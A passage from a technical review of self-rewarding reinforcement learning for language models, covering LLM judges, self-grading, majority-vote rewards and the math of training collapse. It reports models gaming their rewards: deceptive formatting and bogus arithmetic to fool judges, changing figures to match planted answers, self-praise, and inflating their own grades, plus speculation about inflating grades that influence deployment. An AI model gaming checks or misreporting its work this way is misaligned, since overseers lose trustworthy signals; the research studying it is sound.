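Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the validator gives a 90% probability of "Yes" when asked whether each of these answers is correct. Ordinary mistakes make up 39.9% of answers and get 50%. The remaining 0.1% are wrong answers with some feature that misleads the validator, and these get 99%. This validator scores a random right answer above a random wrong one 99.75% of the time.

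If the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

A weaker KL penalty means a smaller $\beta$ and a larger exponent, so $1/\beta$ measures how hard training pushes against the validator. In the example, this gives:

| $1/\beta$ | Average probability of "Yes" | Accuracy | Share of misleading answers |
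|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 74% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 79% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 91% | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% | 96% |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, because they score much lower than right answers. Once they are gone, only the misleading answers score above average, and they slowly replace the right ones. The average probability of "Yes" rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

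Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give two reasons to expect such answers. A judge is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and strong optimisation moves the policy towards these unfamiliar answers. A score also compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks, and the fabricated one is easier to write.

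The model also has to produce a misleading answer occasionally before training can reinforce it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested judges with known biases. Policies learned to exploit a bias towards self-praise on both datasets tested, but no reward hacking appeared in two other settings. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare there for training to find it in the time available. When hacking did occur, it began at widely varying points in training, so a run that shows no hacking may have been too short.

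### Training that nearly matched the true answers

Training against a model's own verdict can work well for a while. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the model judged each solution "correct" or "incorrect". It saw only the final answer, so the model being trained could not sway it with arguments elsewhere in the response.

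Performance rose by about 20% over the starting model with the best of four judging prompts, and by about the same amount when a program checked the arithmetic instead. The other three prompts failed. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt, but the policy later learned to get wrong answers accepted by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations.

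Simonds and colleagues had repeatedly revised the successful prompt to reduce false acceptances, which they could count using the checking program. A developer without such a program would have struggled to tell the good prompt from the three bad ones, since all four looked reliable at first.

They also trained the model on integrals. On a set of simple integrals, the judge rejected roughly 10% of the right answers and accepted roughly 10% of the wrong ones, yet the model kept improving. This fits the filtering formula, under which a judge with these error rates would multiply the odds of a right answer by nine. But the judge accepted a growing share of wrong answers as training went on.

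In a further experiment, the model both wrote its own practice problems and judged its solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee reached 43%, an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues note that this is above GPT-4o's 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the difference means little. They suspect that the frozen judge limited further progress. When GPT-4o judged a stronger Qwen model, the Qwen model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o could solve fewer of the problems than Qwen could.

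A yes-or-no verdict gives the same reward to an answer the judge barely accepts and one it is sure is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) instead based the reward on the judge's probability of answering "Yes". They had Qwen3-4B-Base write six solutions to each grade-school math problem in GSM8K. The same model, with its current weights, then received the problem, one of the solutions and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of its probability of "Yes". Training made a solution more probable if its reward was above the average for the six.

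Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Across six runs, the model improved about as fast as one rewarded only when its answer matched the true answer. Some of the gain probably came from learning the required format, because a solution counted as correct only if its final number was inside a box. But the model rewarded for matching the true answer had to learn the same format, so the comparison is fair.

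Rentschler and Roberts also found that changing the model that wrote the solutions affected accuracy more than changing the model that judged them. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as judges, however, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

### Changing the question

The wording of the validator query can matter more than access to the true answer. In one experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the generator's prompt during training, then replaced it with a random answer at test time. A model rewarded for matching the true answer and a model rewarded for a "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" both learned to justify whatever number the prompt contained. In one problem about downloads over three months, a model correctly calculated a total of 366, then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300 so that the total would match the 540 in its prompt.

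A third model's reward depended instead on whether its solution was judged to lead logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. This model mostly ignored the planted numbers and solved over 80% of the problems.

A model's own judgment can also supplement a reward based on correct answers. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about a supplied passage, with one reward for matching the correct answer and another for its own judgment that the passage supported the answer. They tested it on 300 questions from FaithEval, where the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model should answer from the passage. Its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for a model trained on the correct answers alone.

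The second reward lowered average accuracy on ordinary reading questions, which was 57.0% instead of 62.1%. Most of the loss came from DROP, a dataset that often requires counting or arithmetic, where accuracy was 24.2% instead of 50.7%. One validator query asked whether the solution used only information from the passage, which may have discouraged answers that the model had to calculate.

### What longer training did

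When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy stopped improving, the reward continued to rise but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Many repeated the final answer many times or contained assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

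One of the hacked solutions is to a problem about a customer who has ordered food and wants to know how much more to buy to reach an $18 minimum for free delivery. The order comes to $15, so the answer is $3. The model's solution gives the answer as 12 before doing any calculation. It then lists the correct prices, wrongly adds them up to $18, and writes "18 − 18 + 12 = 12". The judge apparently accepted it because every step looks like the matching step of a real solution.

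Their training loss has no KL penalty, so nothing in it held the model close to its original answers. A penalty might have delayed or prevented the collapse, as the example with different values of $\beta$ suggests, but they did not test one. Stopping early would also have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers. *Co-RL* reports a similar collapse after prolonged training with majority-vote rewards.

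#### More judges

Accuracy still collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts used several judges, in the hope that if one accepted a wrong answer, the others would reject it. They averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes" from four judges: the live model and frozen versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. This made the reward rise more smoothly.

This result is worse for ensembles than it may seem, because averaging log probabilities gives a dissenting judge a lot of influence. If three judges give an answer a 90% probability of "Yes" and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is the same as if all four had given it 29%. A single judge that gave the formulaic solutions a very low probability could therefore have reduced their reward enough that training no longer favored them. Most of the judges seem to have accepted them. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the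 same mistakes on a fixed set of questions, and here training pushed the model toward answers that exploited the judges' shared mistakes.

#### A few true answers

Showing the judge some true answers worked much better. For a small share of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct numerical answer in the judge's prompt before asking whether the solution was correct. With true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

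Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness. A simpler explanation is that the problems work like random audits. The generator cannot distinguish which solutions the judge will compare with a true answer, so a trick has to raise the average reward across all solutions.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose a trick raises the probability of "Yes" from the 90% that an honest right answer would get to 99%. This adds 0.095 to the reward whenever the judge does not have the true answer. When it does, the judge can see that the numbers differ, and its probability of "Yes" falls to some lower value $c$. If a share $a$ of the problems have true answers, the trick loses reward on average when

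$$a\,\big[\log 0.90 - \log c\big] > (1-a)\,\big[\log 0.99 - \log 0.90\big]$$

With true answers for 10% of the problems, $c$ only has to be below about 38%. With 1%, it has to be below about 0.007%, so the judge must reject the mismatch with near certainty. Because the reward is a logarithm, such a rejection brings a very large penalty, which may be why so few true answers had such a large effect. The stricter threshold may also be why 1% was slightly less effective than 10%.

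Comparing two whole numbers is about the easiest judging task. But a summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to put in the judge's prompt, so a model might get a bad response accepted even when the prompt includes a good reference.

#### Live and frozen judges

Rentschler and Roberts got about the same accuracy whether the judge was a frozen snapshot of Qwen3-4B-Base or the live model, which suggests that training on solutions had not changed the model's judgments much. Their extended run used only a live judge, so it is unknown whether a frozen one would have lasted longer. But freezing the judge is not enough to prevent failure, because the Countdown experiments used frozen judges and three of the four prompts still failed.

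Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a live judge and its policy often come to share blind spots instead of improving together. Neither outcome seems likely to be strong here, because training never corrected the judge's verdicts.

### When the grade itself earns the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied a more extreme arrangement, in which a model can raise its own grade directly and so has no need to mislead a judge. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of succeeding. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves.

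Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score, ignoring the grade |
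| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The prompts in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions were the same, so any difference between them comes from rewarding the grade.

#### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting first prove that a model in the Selfgrade condition does best by always giving itself the top grade. Suppose grades run from 0 to 1 and a reward one round later is worth $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is less than 1.

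A model that gives itself a 1 in every round collects

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the largest total possible. Now suppose the model grades itself honestly in the first round and that an honest grade can be at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1 because its work is imperfect. Even if it gets the maximum in every later round, its total is at most

$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

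Subtracting this from the first total leaves $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is always positive. If honest work deserves at most 0.8, each honest grade lowers the model's total by at least 0.2.

The proof assumes that the top grade is always available, however bad the answer is. It does not imply that answers will get worse, because a good answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as a bad answer with that grade.

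#### Grade inflation

The models learned to inflate their grades within the 500 rounds. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed at about 0.05. With the external reward, Llama scored about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

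Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 on film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Mistral inflated its grades in the Selfgrade condition but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can keep doing a task well after its reward stops depending on its performance.

The inflation figures for summaries are hard to interpret on their own. The external score was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. If the models in the Honest condition scored about 0.20, as Llama did with the external reward, their self-grades averaged about 0.75, which might be fair for a decent summary. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence than either figure, though it reflects both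 higher self-grades and lower external scores.

Africa and Ting tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three simple tasks. They note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate even a grade that earns no reward if it recognised that the grade could influence later decisions, such as whether to deploy the model.

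#### What training can change

The two studies train different outputs. Africa and Ting's models write an answer $y$ and then a grade $g$, and the update raises or lowers the probability of both. Leaving out technical corrections, and writing $b$ for a running average of past rewards, the update follows

$$(g - b)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\big]$$

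The second term makes high grades more probable whatever the answer is. In the study by Rentschler and Roberts, the verdict sets the reward $r$, but the update changes only the probability of the answer:

$$(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward for the group of answers to the same problem. A live judge's verdicts can still change, because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts. But a general drift towards "Yes" would raise $r$ and $\bar r$ equally, so training does not favour it. An answer is reinforced only if the judge prefers it to the others in its group. At first the model could earn that preference most easily by being right, but sounding right later became more effective.

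The lemma therefore does not predict the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed, and removing the grade from the rewarded output does not prevent it. A developer who trains a model on its own grades can avoid the lemma's problem by leaving the grade out of the update or by rewarding the grade for accuracy, but the judge's mistakes require a different remedy.

### Training the judge on outside evidence

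In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for grading mathematical proofs accurately. The model also writes proofs in ordinary language, which a program cannot easily check. They found that when a model was asked to write and evaluate a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing errors, so the mathematicians also rated its written analyses. Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported errors are real. Including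 the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

The proof writer then learned to produce a proof followed by an evaluation of it. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the proof writer gives it $s'$, and the meta-verifier gives the evaluation $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

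$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

With a perfect evaluation score ($m = 1$), this gives:

| Verifier's score | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model's grade of its own proof affects its reward, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, but giving the top grade no longer guarantees the top reward. For any given proof, the model gets the highest reward when its grade matches the verifier's. A proof that the verifier wrongly accepts still gets full marks, so the verifier has to improve as the proofs do.

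In each iteration, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then started the proof writer from its weights. To label new proofs, they had the verifier analyse each one many times and the meta-verifier check every reported error. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine error. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

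The best evidence for the finished model comes from experts who graded its proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results relied on an extensive search. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs of the others. Its final verdicts were therefore still informative after training, but the scores do not show how much the meta-verifier or the reward for honest grading contributed.

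#### Kimi K2 and its successors

Moonshot kept updating Kimi K2's critic on checkable tasks, but the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* does not measure whether this improved the critic's judgment on subjective ones. It does not compare K2 trained with and without these updates, or report the critic's accuracy on subjective tasks. K2 did rank fifth overall and first among open models in July 2025 on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous replies, but many other parts of its training could explain this.

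The critic's rubrics also target specific tricks. One rule forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfils the request, which would cover the assurances that Rentschler and Roberts found. Another forbids opening with praise for the user or the question. When it is hard for a program to check whether the response followed an instruction, a separate check looks for false claims that it did.

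These rules block one way of earning a high score from the critic, but they also prohibit disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics favour clear, decisive answers. This increases the incentive to sound confident, and Moonshot's engineers acknowledge that K2 may overstate its certainty as a result.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending language-model judges to coding and search agents. The judges' scores supplement the rewards from checkable results, and Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy cannot adapt to just one. DeepSeek uses V4 as its own reward model and reports highly robust scoring with only a small, varied set of human annotations. Neither company reports a test that isolates the effect of these changes on reward hacking.

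#### Other ways to anchor a judge

A model can also learn self-judgment directly from a reliable checker. *LaSeR* (2025) derives the model's score for its own answer from the probability the model assigns to one chosen token immediately after the answer. While the model trains on problems with checkable answers, an extra loss pulls this score towards the checker's reward. *LaSeR* reports that these scores identify correct answers with high accuracy, which makes them useful for choosing among solutions when no checker is available.

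Another option is to let a program decide part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what an agent will see after it takes an action, such as the output of a command. The model learned to insert praise for itself into these predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers based part of the reward on rules that check whether the prediction is correct. Praise adds no reward where the correct output is fully determined, but a judge still has to score the rest.

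Outside evidence helps only if it is sound. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic and a policy together using the same external reward model, and warns that if this reward is biased, the critic may learn to fit the bias and pass it on to the policy. *Reward Engine* (2026) addresses this by testing an evaluator on counterexamples before using it. Any repair must also pass the cases collected so far, and the evaluator stays frozen while in use. This catches known tricks, but the policy can still find new ones once it starts searching.

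Tests of the trained policy can miss the damage too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reward hacking reduced models' gains on the kind of task they had trained for. A model trained on health questions with a judge biased towards self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 43.2 for one whose judge had a bias about tone. But some of the models that hacked their reward lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another language model.

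## Rewarding agreement among a model's own samples

A model that learns from its own verdicts can learn to write answers that its validator wrongly accepts. One way to avoid this is to drop the validator query and base the reward on how often the model's answers to a question agree, or on how confident the model is while writing them. Generator-validator disagreement then can't arise, but the reward still comes only from the model and can rise while accuracy falls.

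### Majority vote as the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems without using the true answers. Each training step had four parts:

1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The most common final answer to a problem becomes its label.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
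4. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions with above-average rewards more probable.

The majority-vote label can be right even when most of the sampled solutions are wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote will nearly always pick the right one. On such problems, majority voting has a positive generation-verification gap. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, the model is rewarded for giving that wrong answer.

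Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on each of three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 from past AIME competitions, the model's best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level reached by training on true answers, and then fell sharply. The MATH run also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

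As accuracy collapsed on DAPO, the reward jumped. The model had begun writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

A model that answers "1" to every question earns the highest possible average reward, 1, because the reward depends only on whether the answers to a problem match one another. A model that gives its most common answer 60% of the time has an average reward of about 0.6, whether or not that answer is right. A model that always solved every problem would also average 1, but learning to repeat one answer is much easier than learning to solve thousands of hard problems.

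Freezing the labels removes this shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and kept the resulting labels throughout training. Answering "1" to everything then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached with changing labels.

### Sharpening

Majority voting makes a model more certain of the answers it already favours, an effect called sharpening. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works this out for a question with two possible answers and three samples. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer. A reward for a right sample raises the log-odds of the right answer in proportion to $1-p$, and a reward for a wrong sample lowers them in proportion to $p$. Since right samples occur with probability $p$ and wrong ones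 with probability $1-p$, the average change is

$$F = p(1-p)\big(\Pr[\text{reward} \mid \text{right}] - \Pr[\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}]\big)$$

A right sample earns the reward unless both other samples are wrong, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^2$. A wrong sample's chance is $1-p^2$. Subtracting gives $2p-1$, and therefore

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Training makes the right answer more probable if it starts at 60%, where $F$ is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, and less probable if it starts at 40%, where $F$ is −0.048. The change is zero at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of either answer.

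He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a more general result for majority voting with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If the majority answer has probability $p_{\text{maj}}$, the best policy for the current reward gives it

$$p^*_{\text{maj}} = \frac{p_{\text{maj}}\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_{\text{maj}}\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_{\text{maj}}}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training steps move only part of the way to each target. The theorem assumes that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance and that the majority answer never changes. Under these assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, whether right or wrong.

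He and colleagues checked this by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answers started with probabilities of 7% to 15% and reached about 99% within 50 steps. In another test, they trained on each of 25 problems separately with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them.

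But training on many problems together can do more than sharpen the initial answers. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without using the correct answers. If each majority answer had stayed the same, the trained model could have done no better than the original model's majority vote, which was right 50.8% of the time. The trained model reached 68.1%, the equivalent of about five more problems, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

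Training on one problem can also help with another. For each of six problems, He and colleagues trained a model whose highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems outside its training data. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain this transfer or why a collapsed model gives the same answer to different problems.

### Rewarding confidence

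A reward can also measure confidence in a single response. He and colleagues compared four such rewards with majority voting, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems:

| Reward | What raises it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities that are far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
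| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Average log-probability | Probable words throughout the response | Responses became repetitive |
| Negative entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Responses became repetitive |

Rewarding a response's total probability favours short responses. If every word has a probability of 90%, a 10-word response has a probability of 35% and a 100-word response has one of 0.003%. Averaging over words removes this advantage, but a model can raise the average by repeating phrases that are easy to predict.

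He et al. conclude that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, and that accuracy rises and then falls with each. They give a full proof only for majority voting. They also call the pattern universal, which is slightly too strong because self-certainty produced little improvement and no collapse in some settings.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Adding a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, though the paper reports just one penalty weight. Taking more samples per problem made the model collapse sooner, although a vote over more samples is more reliable. With 32 samples, it collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass.

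He and colleagues also propose choosing a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning by its time to collapse. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from training on true answers. This test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven on true answers. Measuring collapse as they define it requires true answers, because it is the point at which the rewards almost never match those based on true answers, although they say the test needs none.

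### Asking for a verdict instead

He and colleagues also tried restoring the validator query. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown number puzzles, using each model's true-or-false verdict on its own expression as the reward. The model checked whether the expression used every number exactly once, contained only valid operations and equaled the target.

Both models became more accurate than they did with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the validator. Their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising.

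Results depended on the prompt, as in the Countdown experiments by Simonds and colleagues. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with one of two validator prompts but not with the other, which He and colleagues had adapted from the Simonds study. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, because checking arithmetic is easier than finding a solution. But a model's judgments of arithmetic can change during training, unlike a program's. The paper is also unclear about whether a program that checks the expressions contributed to the reward or only measured its accuracy. After they recovered, the rewards matched the true ones only somewhat more than half the time, and the experiment did not include majority voting. The experiment shows that a validator query can work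 better than one particular confidence reward on an easily checked task, but not that such a query avoids collapse in general.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

With majority voting, adding training data can make a model less reliable, although it usually helps. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but reward hacking appeared with 512 or more. When the runs with 32 and 512 problems were repeated three times, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

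Training on 32 problems stayed stable even when He and colleagues chose problems where nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers but still improved on other competition problems. Wrong labels on a few problems therefore aren't enough to cause a general collapse.

Ding explains the effect of dataset size by distinguishing between what the model learns about each problem and what it learns about all of them. In a simplified model with two possible answers, labelled + and −, the log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

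$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ is a bias shared by all of them, such as a preference for a particular number. The coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly this bias affects each answer. With $N$ problems and a learning rate of $\eta$, the average change in the log-odds is

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

The first term is sharpening on problem $i$. It shrinks as $N$ grows because training visits each problem less often. The second term is the change in the shared bias, which depends on the average of $F$ over all problems. It does not shrink because every visit to any problem contributes to it.

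Suppose the model gives + with a probability of 60% on half of the problems and 40% on the other half. The values of $F$ are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and the shared bias doesn't change. If a random fluctuation raises the probabilities to about 62% and 42%, the values become 0.057 and −0.039 and no longer cancel. Training then pushes all the problems further towards +, which increases the imbalance again.

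The process reinforces itself only while the model is unsure, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. If the problems had started at 90% and 10%, the same fluctuation would have died out. Sharpening on individual problems moves their probabilities out of this unstable range, so the outcome depends on whether this happens before the shared bias takes over. With more problems, sharpening takes longer and the bias has more time to grow.

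Ding estimates the number of problems above which the model collapses as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $F(a)$ is the size of $F$ at the starting confidence $a$, and $F^\star$ is the largest value of $F$, about 0.096. In simulations, the numerator is about 2.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model starts at 62% on half the problems and 38% on the rest, $F(a)$ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ would reduce this to about 130.

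In simulations with these starting values, the threshold was 536 problems, close to the range that He and colleagues found. The match is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model. How the threshold changes with $\lambda$ is a better test. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60, a factor of about 96, whereas $\lambda^2$ alone would give a factor of 64. Ding attributes the difference to $\delta$ also depending on $\lambda$. Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed, even in much longer runs.

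The theory also fits another result from Shafayat and colleagues. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented reward hacking for three passes through the data and reached accuracy comparable to that from training on the whole set with true answers. This worked even when they selected problems by how often the model's answers agreed, which requires no labels. Their subset was smaller and easier, and the theory predicts that either change would help.

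#### Tests in a small Transformer

Ding also trained small Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The networks trained briefly with labels, then with majority-vote rewards. In one ordinary network, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

A second design removed the shared bias. It required the network to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input changed places, so a general preference for one answer cancelled out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause the collapse, at least in small networks.

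Predicting collapse before training was much harder. Ding used measurements of the initial networks to simulate whether most runs in each setting would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions still ranked risky runs above safer ones fairly well. But one network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some networks, the coupling between problems changed during training, which the theory doesn't allow for.

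Ding added a reward for balance between the two answers across problems. The networks stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but their accuracy still fell to chance because they learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often. A developer who checks only for repeated answers could miss this kind of collapse.

Ding did not test any pretrained language models, and one of Ding's predictions conflicts with results from He and colleagues. Ding's model predicts that taking more samples per problem raises the number of problems needed for collapse, but He and colleagues found in their experiments that it made collapse come sooner.

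### What the convergence guarantees cover

Fu and colleagues prove that self-rewarding training can overcome a weak starting model. Their reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, so the proof concerns the model's confidence rather than its correctness and does not contradict these failures.

The model succeeds on a prompt if it gives its own most likely response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$ after $T$ rounds. With $n$ training examples per round, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which it fails is at most

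$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The starting model affects the result through $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely response, which is large when the model is very unsure. The effect of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so repeated training can succeed where one round might fail. But $\kappa_0$ does not measure whether the most likely response is right, and a model that became certain of a wrong response to every prompt would count as a complete success.

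The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the policy that best balances the reward against the KL penalty, and that the penalty is weak enough for the number of examples. The most likely response must have a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt in every round, and $\gamma$, its lead over the runner-up in log-probability, must stay above zero. These last two conditions must hold throughout training, so a developer can't confirm them by testing only the starting model.

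The condition on $c$ is also demanding for long responses. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 99%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004. $A/\sqrt n$ then falls below 1 only with more than about 23,000 examples per round, and the other factors loosen the bound further. The theorem therefore guarantees little for long reasoning, where many different texts can lead to the same answer.

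### Which true answers to buy

A few true answers can help decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and found that accuracy on them peaked at nearly the same time as accuracy on the other tests. Stopping there preserves the gains so far, but further gains require using true answers in the reward.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong majority labels cause the collapse. Accuracy collapsed when they trained three Qwen3 models on all the majority labels, but stayed stable when they repeated the training and ignored every problem whose label was wrong. Identifying the wrong labels required the true answers, so this was a diagnostic test rather than a practical method.

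They then asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting. How strongly training pushes a solution's probability up or down depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. Wang, Lu and colleagues compare the advantages $A$ under the true answer with the advantages $\tilde A$ under the majority label:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

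For eight solutions to a problem, some possible values are:

| Final answers | Gap $s$ |
|---|---|
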